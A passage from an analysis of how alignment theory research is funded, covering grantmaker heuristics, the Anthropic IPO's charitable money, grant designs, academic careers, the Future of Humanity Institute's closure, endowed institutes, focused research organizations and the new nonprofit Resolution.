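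Grantmakers also save time by using quick rules. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that also makes grants, says in *Grantmaking* that it has limited evaluation capacity, so it considers only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP research areas* (2025) listed 21 topics, starred its favourites and warned that topics marked with a dagger would face a high bar. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity funded largely by Coefficient, mentions in its guide *Grantmaking for AI safety* a grantmaker who looks for the fact that would let him say no fastest.

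Nomination could suit theory quite well, because one of the few people able to judge an unusual agenda can vouch for it. But a newcomer whom none of them knows can't get nominated. Lists of topics help theorists whose work fits the list and push others towards the listed topics. Looking for the quickest reason to reject a proposal is probably the worst rule for early theory, since it is easy to find reasons to reject a half-formed idea, and the reasons to fund it take longer to understand.

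Slower evaluation would help only if evaluators used the time to understand the ideas, and their job makes this difficult. Hazell says grantmakers have to know a little about many areas and defer to others on much of the rest, and advises anyone who wants to spend six months on a single question to do something else.

### What the Anthropic money changes

The AI company Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources of charitable money that depend on its shares: the 5% of its stock that the company has put into a Public Benefit Fund, the shares employees have pledged, and the shares Anthropic adds to match those pledges. Together they were worth about $144 billion on 23 November. The seven founders have also promised to give away 80% of their holdings, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but those pledges are not legally binding.

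Little of this money can reach a theorist before spring 2027, when many employees will first be able to sell or donate most of their shares. The Public Benefit Fund has not said when it will start to pay out, and nobody knows what share of the money will go to AI safety, let alone theory. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projects that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That projection covers all causes and assumes that OpenAI goes public too.

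More money makes the shortage of evaluators worse. If 1% of the $144 billion went to AI safety, that would be $1.4 billion, more than Coefficient expected to spend on AI in 2026. Giving it away in one year would take 14 to 48 more grantmakers at Muehlhauser's figure of $30–100 million each, and Hazell counted 30 to 60 in the whole field. Spending it over several years would ease the problem. Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit matches donors with scientific projects, warns in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". In the short run, the most likely result is more very large grants to organisations that funders already trust. If experienced grantmakers concentrate on those, an independent theorist could find it harder to get anyone's attention.

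Employees who give their own money could have the opposite effect. About half of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 staff take part in the donation programme. One estimate puts their pledges at $23 billion, or nearly $9 million per participant, though the amounts must vary enormously. Six years of a theorist's salary and expenses would cost $900,000. An employee who understands the research could decide alone to fund it, without relying on a panel or a grant programme that might close.

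Many will probably give through donor-advised funds, accounts at a charity from which the donor recommends grants later. These accounts have no yearly payout requirement, so money can sit in them for years. Critics dislike this, but a donor could also use it to set aside a theorist's whole six years of funding in advance. In the United States, such funds generally can't pay individuals, so a nonprofit would have to employ the theorist. The donor should also sell the shares first, because a fall in their price would shorten the funding. Anthropic's stock fell from $97.17 at its first day's close to $87.64 two trading days later, which would have cut six years of funding to about five years and five months.

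### Changes to the grants themselves

Most proposals for better grants don't require a new institution. Many funders can already make a multi-year award with one review in the middle, which is a form of staged funding with fewer stages. Hazell says that grantmakers can lengthen a grant or make its second half depend on milestones, and 80,000 Hours says that one option for grantmakers is to guarantee more money if milestones are met.

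The value of a three-year award with a review halfway through depends on how strict the review is. To be funded for six years, a theorist would have to pass two of these reviews and one renewal. If 80% pass each review, the same rate as for a renewal, the chance of six funded years is 0.8³, or 51%. If the reviews stop only work that has plainly gone wrong and 95% pass, the chance is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.95, or 72%, compared with 33% under one-year grants. The funder would carry out two full evaluations and two lighter reviews instead of six full evaluations.

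If the milestone is a theorem, the award becomes two 18-month grants, with the usual pressure to choose a safe problem. A better milestone would be a written account of what the theorist tried, what failed and why the next attempt looks more promising, read by somebody who knows the subject. The drawback is that the funder can't withdraw as quickly. If an idea fails in the fourth month, the theorist still has 14 months before the review, although a good theorist will use them to find another idea.

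No one in AI safety seems to have advocated yet that funders guarantee a final year of funding whenever they refuse a renewal. The closest precedents are the wind-down time that the Howard Hughes institute allowed and the severance pay in the lemonade experiment. A final year would mainly help grantees who are surprised by a refusal. 80,000 Hours has heard several stories of grantees who were shocked to lose their funding even though the grantmaker had tried to warn them. With a year's notice, they could look for another funder and write up unfinished ideas for others to use. If the extra time raised the chance of finding other money from 50% to 75%, the chance of staying funded through any one renewal would rise from 90% to 95%.

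A fund that makes one-year grants, renews 80% of them, and gives everyone else a final year of funding would spend a sixth of its budget on those final years. With three-year grants the share would be about 6%, because fewer people come up for renewal each year. Six months of final funding would cost roughly half as much and might be enough if other funders decide quickly.

General support for researchers with a track record does the most to address the complaint about legible output. It is close to the "sort of tenure" that Evan Hubinger wanted for researchers like Wentworth, and AI safety grantmakers can already make unrestricted grants. The theorist can drop a definition without asking permission, and the funder can evaluate past work more easily than a plan. Sempere also found that people did better when they had done similar work before, which supports this approach.

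General support awarded on a researcher's record doesn't help people who have no record yet, and they need someone to fund the years in which they build one. MIRI did this for Abram Demski. Funders would also have to decide what counts as proof of ability. Wentworth has only an undergraduate degree, so a rule based on qualifications would have excluded him, but his public writing gave the Long-Term Future Fund's managers plenty to judge. A sensible fund might spend part of its theory budget on general support and the rest on first grants to newcomers. It would need to review that split regularly, because supporting the same people again is less work than assessing new ones.

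Regranting deals with the shortage of evaluators. The funder gives several individuals money to grant, and each decides alone where it goes. Manifund is the main example in AI safety, and according to the funder bulletin it can complete a grant within days. A regrantor who works on theory can recognise a good idea without waiting for a write-up that a generalist would understand. Tastes also vary more among individuals than within a committee. One grantmaker writes in *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence* that he looks for technical work ambitious enough to possibly apply even to superintelligent systems, a criterion that would exclude much of what large funders support.

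The weakness of regranting is its scale. Manifund's average grant would support a theorist paid $150,000 a year for about two months. The theorist would have to collect several such grants and start again the next year, unless regrantors had bigger budgets and permission to commit them for longer. A regrantor whose own budget runs out after a year can't promise anyone three years of funding. Regrantors also tend to fund people they know, which risks favouritism in a field of a few dozen theorists. Manifund publishes everything on its platform, so outsiders can notice favouritism.

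The last proposal, from Gross and Bergstrom, is to pay for past results. Manifund has experimented with a version called impact certificates, in which investors fund a project at the start and can later sell their stake to a donor who values what it achieved. In principle this suits long agendas, because nobody has to judge an idea in its first year.

A theorist working toward a prize still needs an income before winning it. Suppose an agenda takes six years at $150,000 a year and has a one in three chance of success. The prize would have to be at least $2.7 million for the expected payout to match the cost, and more to compensate for the risk of ending up with nothing. An investor could pay the salary in exchange for most of the prize, but would then have to judge the theorist's ability in the first year, which the prize was supposed to make unnecessary. The investor would also need to trust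 that a donor will still be there in six years and will understand the result. Prizes would work better as an addition to salaries. For instance, a theorist whose old definition has proved useful could receive three more years of general support.

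## Universities and endowed institutes

Under all these proposals, a theorist would still have to apply for money every few years. Universities and endowed institutes are older ways to pay for slow research. A university can offer a salary for life, but only after about 15 years of selection, and in exchange for teaching. An endowed institute, funded mainly by the investment returns of a permanent fund, can offer the same security without the teaching, though to far fewer people.

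### From the doctorate to tenure

A doctorate in mathematics or computer science at an American university usually takes five or six years. Departments commonly promise about five years of funding to students who make reasonable progress and help with teaching. British doctorates usually last three or four years, at least as long as any term the current grant programmes advertise. A student can spend two years on a definition that fails and still graduate.

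Funders can buy this research time cheaply. Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 over four years for Princeton, largely so that two of Elad Hazan's graduate students could explore moving from optimisation algorithms to alignment. That is $62,500 per student per year, including some course development and teaching, which is less than half the $150,000 given earlier for an independent theorist.

The student does need a supervisor who accepts the topic and examiners who can judge it. Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo, works on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable explanation of the data and favours the shorter ones. He lectured on it in November 2025 at a programme on the mathematics of AI safety hosted by the University of Sydney. The theory dates from the 1960s and has a large mathematical literature, so examiners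 are easy to find. A student who wanted to define "agent" from scratch would have more trouble finding them.

Postdoctoral posts, which usually last one to three years, put researchers under nearly the same pressure as short grants. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, advertised two-year alignment fellowships starting in autumn 2026 and asked candidates to write to him by mid-January. If other employers keep a similar calendar, his fellows would have to apply for their next jobs about 16 months after they arrive. A fellow who spent the first year discarding definitions would then have four months to produce something for the application.

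The posts also disrupt people's lives. Mann (2014) wrote in *Math and Programming* that he expected to move every three years for six to nine years, without choosing where, and had decided he didn't want to. He is only one mathematician, but anyone who leaves for this reason counts as a failure on the retention test, just like someone who runs out of money.

An assistant professor on the tenure track has about six years before the university decides whether to keep them permanently. The contract is long, but the severe test at the end can push people towards safe problems, as Manso's model predicts. The university relies heavily on letters from outside experts, and few people are competent to judge work in agent foundations, so a candidate has good reason to write papers for a larger and better-known field.

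Most people never reach that test. A commenter on *AI x-risk reduction*, an essay about choosing academia over industry, calls a tenure-track job at a top-20 university "really hard" to get, and thinks a research post in industry is easier. Suppose a new PhD has an 80% chance of getting each of two postdoctoral posts, then a 20% chance of a tenure-track job and an 80% chance of tenure. The chance of getting all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 10%. The whole path takes roughly 16 years. A theorist on one-year grants would need 15 renewals to last that long, and with an 80% chance at each, would have a 3.5% chance of getting them all. Under these assumptions the university path is safer, but nearly all of its risk lies in getting the tenure-track job, when the theorist is already in their thirties.

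Tenure protects a professor's salary and choice of topic. Andrew Wiles was a tenured professor at Princeton when he spent seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem, mostly in secret. Even with tenure, he held back some finished work and published it in small pieces so that nobody would wonder what he was doing.

*Tenure and research trajectories* (Tripodi et al., 2025) covers more than 12,000 American academics. Their publication rates rose sharply on the tenure track and peaked just before tenure. Afterwards, rates stayed high in laboratory subjects but fell substantially in subjects such as mathematics. Academics also produced more novel work after tenure but fewer highly cited papers. These results fit the survey finding that longer grants encouraged risk-taking among tenured professors but not untenured ones. They also fit the explanation that some people work less once their job is safe,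 and publication records can't fully separate the two explanations.

Tenure doesn't guarantee time for research. An anonymous academic interviewed in Nottingham's *academia and rationality pt 2* says research is only a very small part of a professor's job. If a professor can spend 40% of their time on research, they will do 2.4 years of it in six years, less than the 3.7 years that a full-time theorist on one-year grants can expect. Over 30 years, however, the professor gets 12 years of research and the theorist about five. Tenure therefore does little for a single six-year agenda, but it helps a great deal if a researcher will need several attempts.

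### What professors have done for alignment theory

The Cooperative AI Foundation's first major grant was $500,000 for Vincent Conitzer's Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University. The lab develops game theory and decision theory for advanced AI agents. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prof. Vincent Conitzer*, he explains that designers can make such agents fundamentally unlike human strategists, and many intuitions about both theories then start to fail. For instance, two copies of one program can each predict what the other will do. This work is close to agent foundations, and the lab is in an ordinary computer science department.

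The grant ran from 2021 to 2025, so it paid about $125,000 a year, less than the cost of one independent theorist. But another donor, the Center on Emerging Risk Research, was to add $3 million. If that money covered the same four years, the lab would have had a total of about $875,000 a year for postdocs, doctoral students and other costs. The smaller grant alone is therefore a misleading guide to what it takes to start a theory group.

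Conitzer's was also the longest of the 12 grants that the Cooperative AI Foundation listed at the end of 2024. None of the other 11 spanned more than three calendar years, and nearly all went to universities. One paid $123,682 for Joseph Halpern at Cornell to look for a useful definition of intention, including the shared intention of a group. Work on a problem like that may produce no results after two years, but Halpern is an established professor with a salary, so he can keep thinking about it after the grant ends. A short, small grant may be adequate for someone in his position.

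Aaronson's grant at Austin is larger. Good Ventures, a foundation that makes grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, lists it at $1,650,000 over three years, or $550,000 a year, for research at the intersection of AI safety and computational complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. In *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*, Aaronson says he will use the grant to build a group of students and postdocs, which will also act as a "consulting shop" for alignment researchers with theoretical problems.

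Aaronson announced the grant in spring 2025, so it should end around 2028. A doctoral student who joined him in autumn 2026 would have about three years left when it ends. The department can probably find the student teaching work, but only Aaronson has a secure job. Everyone else in the group depends on his next grant, much like the postdocs in the NIH study. Public money is not a reliable fallback either. Aaronson wrote in the same announcement that his quantum computing research depended partly on the future of the US National Science Foundation, which had reportedly just halved its new graduate fellowships.

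In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk published in December 2025, Aaronson acknowledges that after a few years he still has no systematic answer to what theorists can do for alignment. He said this while advertising for students, but a researcher whose grant was soon due for renewal would be taking a risk by saying publicly that the central question remains open. Aaronson does have a collection of separate problems where he thinks theory has helped or might help. One is watermarking, which hides a statistical signal in a language model's word choices to show where the text came from. He worked out a method while on leave at OpenAI, which never deployed it.

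Universities are also better than single-salary grants at training successors. ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, was once Aaronson's student, and Eric Neyman, who works there, earned his doctorate at Columbia. ARC offers visits of about ten weeks to graduate students and postdocs, and some of Aaronson's students work closely with its team. ARC's research on heuristic arguments therefore relies on universities to spend years training people it can then hire.

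AI safety research has also moved from universities to companies and to nonprofits with more resources, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Alexander Turner spent most of his years of theoretical work at universities. The Long-Term Future Fund supported his doctorate, and he held a postdoctoral post at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI before joining Google DeepMind. He has since resigned over the company's contract with the US military, as Shapira reports in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*.

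### Why Daniel Murfet gave up tenure

Daniel Murfet, an algebraic geometer, left a permanent job at the University of Melbourne, the kind of position other theorists compete for. After the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, he began to suspect that machines would one day reproduce his life's work for a few cents' worth of electricity. He lost some of his passion for his old subjects and turned to mathematics that might matter as such machines were developed.

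Murfet returned to a book by Sumio Watanabe, which had made no sense to him years before, because of research showing that AI systems improve predictably as they grow. Watanabe invented singular learning theory, which uses algebraic geometry to study how a model learns from data. At the time, almost every mathematician Murfet knew considered deep learning a fad. Tenure allowed him to change fields without convincing a funder or his colleagues that he was right. He worked on the subject for several years before he left his tenured position, and a one-year grant probably would not have funded that work.

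Daniel Murfet writes in MATS's *Daniel Murfet (Dan)* that he left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies the theory to AI safety. He wanted to do this full-time, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Embryology of AI*. He doesn't seem to have blamed the university publicly, but he may have had two other reasons to leave. Timaeus was applying the theory to models with seven billion parameters, which takes engineers and computing that a pure mathematics department rarely has. Nobody around him in Melbourne had shared his interest in AI safety at first, and moving gave him colleagues who did. He later co-founded Resolution.

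Murfet's case is evidence that a tenured post is a good place to start an unusual research agenda but not to finish one. He had a senior academic's reputation and savings when he resigned, so leaving was less risky for him than it would be for a postdoc.

### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

Murfet chose to leave, but staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) lost their university home even though donors still wanted to support them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 with enough money to pay a few people for three years, and it lasted 19. Its researchers were among the first academics to study the risks of superintelligent AI, and they worked on alignment, forecasting and the ethics of the far future.

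The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) offered much of what a theorist doing slow work needs. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes a place with no teaching requirements and decreasing pressure to publish in journals. However, the staff had temporary contracts, and FHI belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which controlled its hiring and fundraising. According to FHI's closing statement, the Faculty froze both in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

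The freeze made donors' money hard to use. Jan Kulveit wanted to expand a project he had led at FHI to forecast the spread of COVID-19, and a philanthropic funder offered to pay. The university found the grant too complicated to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened. Getting one small grant paid into FHI's account had once taken 308 emails, and staff began using "the Oxford" as a unit for that amount of work.

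The parties disagree about whose fault this was. Every former staff member Ough spoke to about the freezes believed the university intended to throttle the institute. In a final report quoted in Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*, the FHI researcher Anders Sandberg wrote of "gradual suffocation". But another former member, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". In his 2021 resignation letter, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its scholars programme, told Bostrom that he had put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with the university. Sandberg also acknowledged in his report that FHI might have needed to invest more in university politics, according to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*.

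Oxford has said only that it decided to close FHI after reviewing its research structures. Bostrom says the university told him it lacked the capacity to manage the institute. In 2023 the university had also suspended him for months while it investigated a racist email he wrote in 1996. It cleared him that August, and he says it told him the affair played no part in the closure. During the suspension, university officials would not discuss the institute's future with the remaining staff, because that was the director's responsibility.

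These quarrels reflected a deeper disagreement about what counted as good work. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the Faculty valued widely cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. FHI also employed more non-philosophers than philosophers and had grown larger than the Faculty. A theory group that pursues unusual questions with outside funding could easily have the same conflicts with its host.

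Even a donor's promise of ten years' salary could not have saved an FHI researcher's job, because the host university made the decision. Longer grants don't reduce this kind of renewal risk. An independent nonprofit could reduce it by holding the money and employing the researchers, while the university provides only desks and visiting titles. FHI's leaders discussed leaving Oxford, but the staff valued the connection and were reluctant to go.

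FHI's research survived better than the institute itself. The Centre for the Governance of AI had already become independent, Toby Ord continued at another Oxford institute, and former members went to AI companies, government and nonprofits. FHI did well on succession but failed to retain its people at the very end, and most of them could then find other work because FHI had made them well known.

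### How endowed institutes work

An institute with its own endowment does not answer to a university faculty. The best-known example is the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which Louis Bamberger and his sister Caroline Bamberger Fuld founded in 1930 with $5 million from the sale of their department store. It has no students. Investment returns pay the largest share of its costs, and gifts and grants pay most of the rest.

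Few people at the institute have permanent jobs there. It has roughly 30 professors and more than 200 visiting members each year. Most visitors stay for a year or less, although young physicists often get three years or more. By the definitions used here, a typical visit is a short grant. This arrangement works because many visitors have permanent jobs elsewhere and come for a year without teaching, but for a young visitor it is one more temporary post. Aaronson, for example, did one postdoc there and another at Waterloo, according to the Simons Foundation's *Scott Aaronson*.

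The Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics in Waterloo, Canada, uses both private and government money to employ permanent faculty and postdocs, who normally stay for three years. Mike Lazaridis, who co-founded the company behind the BlackBerry, launched it in 1999 and gave it $100 million. The governments of Canada and Ontario have since paid a large part of its running costs, usually in commitments of about five years. Perimeter therefore needs renewals too, but a large institute with a private fund can survive a bad negotiation much more easily than a single theorist can.

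### Do such places produce results?

Albert Einstein, Kurt Gödel, John von Neumann and many Fields medallists have worked at the Princeton institute, but this is weak evidence that its model works. The institute chose people who were already outstanding, and most of its visitors did much of their best work elsewhere. Nobody seems to have studied an endowed institute for theory as carefully as Azoulay and colleagues studied the Howard Hughes investigators.

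Critics say that freedom from duties can make people less productive. Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, argued in his 1986 talk *You and Your Research* that the Institute for Advanced Study had ruined more good scientists than any institution had created, judging by their work before and after they arrived. The physicist Richard Feynman wrote in his memoirs that people with nothing to do but think feel guilty when no ideas come, and have no students or experimenters to ask them questions. He added that teaching at least gave him something useful to do when he had no ideas.

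Hamming's comparison is unfair to the institute, which appoints people soon after their best work, so most of them would look worse afterwards wherever they went. *Prizes and Productivity* (Borjas and Doran, 2015) avoids this problem by comparing Fields medalists with mathematicians of similar achievement who did not win. The two groups published at similar rates until the year of the award, then the winners published less. They had begun to study unfamiliar topics, which takes time away from writing papers. Winning the medal is different from holding a job without duties, but both remove the need to prove oneself.

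Whether this decline is a loss depends on the field. Gödel published only a handful of papers after he became a permanent member of the institute in 1946, but one of them showed that Einstein's equations allow a universe in which someone could travel into their own past. Alignment theory needs people who will spend years learning an unfamiliar subject, as Murfet did, so a funder should not worry much about a lower paper count. Feynman's complaint about isolation is more serious, because a theorist who never meets anyone who trains AI systems can easily prove theorems about systems that nobody will build. An alignment institute could reduce this risk by locating near experimental groups and asking its members to supervise a student or two.

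### What $100 million would buy

An endowment of $100 million that pays out 4% a year provides $4 million a year. At $250,000 per researcher, including overheads, that supports 16 people indefinitely. A donor who spent the same $100 million over five years could support 80 people for that time, or 400 researcher-years in total. The endowment would take 25 years to fund as much research.

There are options besides these two. The table assumes that unspent money earns 4% a year after inflation, which raises the five-year figure to about 90.

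| Period over which the fund spends everything | Researchers supported at any time |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 90 |
| 10 years | 49 |
| 20 years | 29 |
| 30 years | 23 |
| Never | 16 |

A 20-year fund would support almost twice as many people as a permanent one and would still give each of them time for three six-year agendas. A permanent fund is the better choice only for a donor who wants to support theorists who will start their careers after those 20 years.

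The result also depends on how much each researcher costs. Timaeus advertised salaries of $70,000 to $140,000 in 2025, so $250,000 a year per researcher leaves generous room for overheads or senior staff. At $150,000 each, $4 million a year would pay for about 27 theorists. A permanent post at that rate would need an endowment of $3.75 million, about as much as four six-year grants.

Investment returns matter even more. If the fund earned 2% after inflation and kept paying out $4 million a year in today's money, it would run out after 35 years. Salaries could also outgrow inflation, particularly if the institute had to compete with AI companies for mathematicians.

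An institute with sixteen permanent posts would have few openings for newcomers. If people stayed for 30 years, a post would open about once every two years, and a bad early hire could hold one for decades. The institute could instead make eight posts permanent and turn the other eight into four-year fellowships, which would admit two new fellows a year. The permanent members could judge whether a fellow's failed projects had been reasonable attempts.

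### No endowed institute for alignment theory yet

Nobody appears to have built an endowed institute for alignment theory or published a detailed plan for one. The closest thing may be the Cooperative AI Foundation. The donor that promised Conitzer's lab $3 million set it up with $15 million. The EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* calls this money an endowment, but the foundation uses it for grants, scholarships and events and does not employ theorists for the long term. A permanent fund of $15 million would yield only $600,000 a year at 4%, enough for four theorists at $150,000 each.

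Money is no longer the main obstacle. The $108 million already committed to Resolution would have endowed 17 posts at $250,000 a year each. A sum of $100 million is about 0.07% of the charitable money tied to Anthropic's shares. Many donors who care about alignment expect advanced AI soon, so they would rather pay for 80 researchers now than for 16 in every future decade.

An endowed chair would be a cheaper experiment. A donor gives a university a permanent fund that pays for one professorship, usually with tenure. Aaronson already holds one at Austin, although it isn't reserved for alignment. At a 4% annual payout, a chair that costs $250,000 a year needs a fund of $6.25 million, and the university supplies the students, colleagues and library. The donor would have to let the university choose the professor. A tenured professor is free to lose interest in alignment, and a successor may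 have no interest in it, so the donor should state the chair's subject precisely.

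## Large nonprofits and focused research organizations

A focused research organization (FRO) is a nonprofit with a full-time team and one defined scientific or technical goal. It spends all its money within a few years, whereas an endowed institute spends its returns and keeps its capital. An FRO with $20 million for five years has $4 million a year, as much as a permanent fund of $100 million would provide at a 4% annual payout.

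MIRI and the new nonprofit Resolution are large organizations with no planned end. Like focused research organizations (FROs), they pay researchers a salary and handle the fundraising. Their theorists don't have to persuade a grant panel every year, but they depend on the organization's leaders continuing to believe in the work.

### What a focused research organization is

Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues described focused research organizations in *Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups* (*Nature*, 2022). They suggested a budget of $20–100 million for about five years and a full-time staff of scientists, engineers and executives. The team would pursue milestones it had set in advance, such as a tenfold improvement in the resolution of a measurement system.

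Adam Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research in 2021 to help start FROs. It looks for donors and does not fund FROs itself. According to its *Get involved* page, it has secured almost $400 million from more than 30 donors. In 2025, after almost a dozen launches, Marblestone and Gamick wrote in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* that a typical FRO has 10 to 30 staff and a budget of $20–50 million over three to seven years. A project in the middle of that range, with 20 people and $35 million for five years, costs $350,000 per person per year. That is more than twice the $150,000 assumed here for an independent theorist, partly because FROs often hire engineers at industry wages.

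Five years of funding removes much of the renewal risk, but an FRO can still run short halfway through. Marblestone and Gamick found it especially hard to raise money at that point, so they try to secure as much of the budget as possible at the start. Some donors make their contributions conditional on progress, so part of the money may still arrive in stages.

### Can a theory agenda have a fixed goal?

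Convergent Research's *About Focused Research Organizations* contrasts FROs with "open-ended, blue-sky research". An FRO may change its strategy but not its goal. The page lists common mistakes in proposals, including hiring 20 of the best researchers to pursue their own ideas in the same building and working directly on the biggest intellectual challenge in the field. A proposal for an agent foundations institute would probably make both mistakes.

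Whatever Convergent's preferences, a team looking for the right definition of an agent cannot write a good milestone for that work. "A definition that most researchers accept" depends on other people's opinions, and the team could meet a milestone of "three theorems about our definition" with a useless definition.

Convergent has become more flexible about milestones. Its early proposals copied DARPA, the US defence research agency, which writes specific quantitative goals into its contracts. Marblestone and Gamick found that teams could rarely forecast the right milestones years ahead. They now advise a clear long-term aim, intermediate goals that can change, and a few points at which the team decides whether to abandon the project. A theory group could work this way, for example by agreeing to drop a definition if nobody outside the group has used it after two years. But an FRO must also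 produce something that many other people will use, such as a tool or a dataset, and most theory agendas are far from producing anything like that.

A research agenda may fit the focused research organization model better in its later years. ARC's work on heuristic arguments, for example, includes estimating how likely a neural network is to do something very rare. A team could aim for a method that makes such estimates with a tenth of the computing that random testing needs, and anyone could check whether it had succeeded. But researchers could choose that goal only after years of work on what a heuristic argument is, and someone had to fund that work before there was a fixed goal.

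The Lean FRO, which Convergent supports, had a much clearer starting point. It develops Lean, a language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check. Lean already had users, so the team could see what was missing. Lean FRO (2023) announced a five-year mission to make Lean easier to use, better at handling large projects and able to complete more of a proof automatically.

In its roadmap for September 2026 to February 2027, the Lean team promises a tool that formats code and a simple command for rechecking a proof with independently written software. For its user interface, it counts active users and the documents they publish. The roadmap also leaves time for slow work, as the team will spend the period designing deep changes to Lean's compiler and start building them only in 2027.

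Even with such concrete tasks, the Lean FRO has replaced its yearly plans with six-month ones because the field changes too quickly. It has also decided not to build a debugger for now, since AI agents are already good at finding bugs. If plans for existing software go out of date this fast, a five-year list of milestones for a new theory would probably be unrealistic.

The Lean FRO also has a plan for the end of its term. In an earlier roadmap, it hoped to become a foundation like those that support the Rust programming language and Linux. Companies that use Lean have a reason to help pay for such a foundation. Few companies would have a similar reason to fund an unfinished theory of agency, so the researchers developing it would have to go back to applying for grants.

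FROs could still help theorists by building tools for them, as the Lean FRO does. ARIA and Convergent invited proposals for FROs in several fields, including mathematics for safe AI, and received nearly 100. Five teams won places in a six-month residency to develop their ideas, which range from sharing environmental data to hardware for AI governance. In an interview with the Federation of American Scientists, one proponent called the FRO model "still an experiment" and said it fills one of many gaps.

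### Resolution

Resolution has no fixed term and no single milestone. Researchers from UK AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, the nonprofit where Daniel Murfet directed research, founded it in June 2026 under the name Sequent. One of ARIA's opportunity seeds had partly funded Timaeus's work on singular learning theory. Timaeus and Resolution have since merged. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reported that Resolution had almost 30 staff by August. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 within two years of its launch, many of them in Berkeley.

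At its launch, Resolution hoped to raise $100–150 million. Coefficient Giving's base grant of $108 million falls within that range, and the conditional $52 million would bring the total to $160 million. Resolution reports that six weeks passed between the first conversation and the confirmed grant.

The sum is very large for the field. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $157 million for technical AI safety in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. If Resolution also receives the conditional part, this grant alone will exceed that total.

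Resolution's announcement does not specify how long the grant is meant to last. At the FRO rate of $350,000 per person per year, the base amount would support 60 people for about five years, and the full sum would support them for about seven and a half. The money may run out sooner because Resolution pays well above nonprofit and academic norms and plans to use a lot of computing.

Resolution wants a principled reason to expect that an AI system that behaves well in tests will also behave well where people cannot easily check. That reason could come from a better understanding of how neural networks learn, or from an "asymptotic guarantee", a proof that a training method makes unsafe behaviour sufficiently unlikely if there is enough data and training time. Resolution hopes to prove such a guarantee under simplifying assumptions and then bring actual training closer to those assumptions.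 It does not expect to prove one for real neural networks.

At Resolution, a handful of research directors will each have substantial control over the direction, hiring and culture of one area, and will report to Geoffrey Irving. This arrangement could give theorists much of the tolerance for early failure that a series of short grants lacks. A theorist whose new definition failed could return to an older framework or move to another area without losing their salary. The job advertisement for a chief operating officer includes the question of how to sustain a culture of celebrating negative results.

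However, a director still has to keep Irving's confidence, and nobody has promised any area six years. Resolution also wants its theory to influence the training of leading AI models within a few years. It lists agent foundations and heuristic arguments among the areas that interest it, and expects some of their ideas to help with today's language models. Applying ideas this early may be a sensible way to use a long agenda, but it could favour the parts that are nearly ready over the definitions that still need years of work. Resolution admits that urgent work could crowd out its more unusual bets.

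### One large organization or many small ones

Resolution argues for a single organization mainly because it expects ideas from different areas to complete each other. Game theory might show that two AI systems in a debate would both be honest if each played its best strategy. That result would be useless if ordinary training never led the systems to those strategies, and whether it does is a question for learning theory. Colleagues in one building can compare results every day, while groups in separate organizations that compare them every six months will do so only six times in three years.

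Resolution's other arguments for a large organization are practical. It expects AI companies to keep their strongest models from outsiders with poor security, and good security is expensive for a team of five. A large organization can spread that cost over many projects, along with the cost of the engineers and computing needed for Resolution's plan to automate much of the research. It is also easier for donors to fund. This last argument is convincing because Coefficient is short of grantmakers, but a funder with more staff could support ten small groups instead.

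It is uncertain how much theorists gain from working together. Resolution's main example of such gains is its founders' experience of combining work from UK AISI and Timaeus. Fortin and Currie found a weak link between grant size and impact, which is some reason for doubt, although they did not study whether people worked in the same building. Several independent groups sharing an office might have many of the same conversations without sharing a budget or a director.

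Separate groups, like theorists on separate grants, are also less likely to disappear together. If each of ten groups had a 20% chance of closing within five years, for unrelated reasons, the chance of losing all ten would be about one in ten million, compared with 20% for a single organization. In practice the gap is narrower, because groups that all rely on Coefficient could lose their funding at the same time. Resolution currently relies entirely on Coefficient but hopes to find more funders.

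Resolution acknowledges that it could harm smaller groups. Funders cannot easily spend more on alignment because so few experienced researchers can lead new teams, and Resolution will try to hire from the same few. If a small theory group loses its senior researcher, it may have no one left who can supervise its students. Resolution does not plan to train beginners to replace the researchers it hires, although it thinks healthy fields need close contact between generations. It has asked for suggestions on how to create jobs, perhaps similar to postdocs, for younger researchers with their own agendas. It also plans to advocate for smaller organizations with funders.

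Some of the people Resolution hires would otherwise have gone to AI companies. Its pay won't match the equity those companies offer, but it may be enough to keep a theorist who wants to stay in theory and has a family to support. Resolution will probably be good at keeping researchers and building on their earlier work, but it will depend on universities and smaller groups for new researchers.

### Other new organizations

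Resolution reports that two other theory organizations, ARC and Simplex, are also expanding. Simplex applies methods from physics to the internal workings of neural networks. The growth of both organizations weakens the fear that one organization will absorb the whole field, but it also means more employers are competing for the same people.

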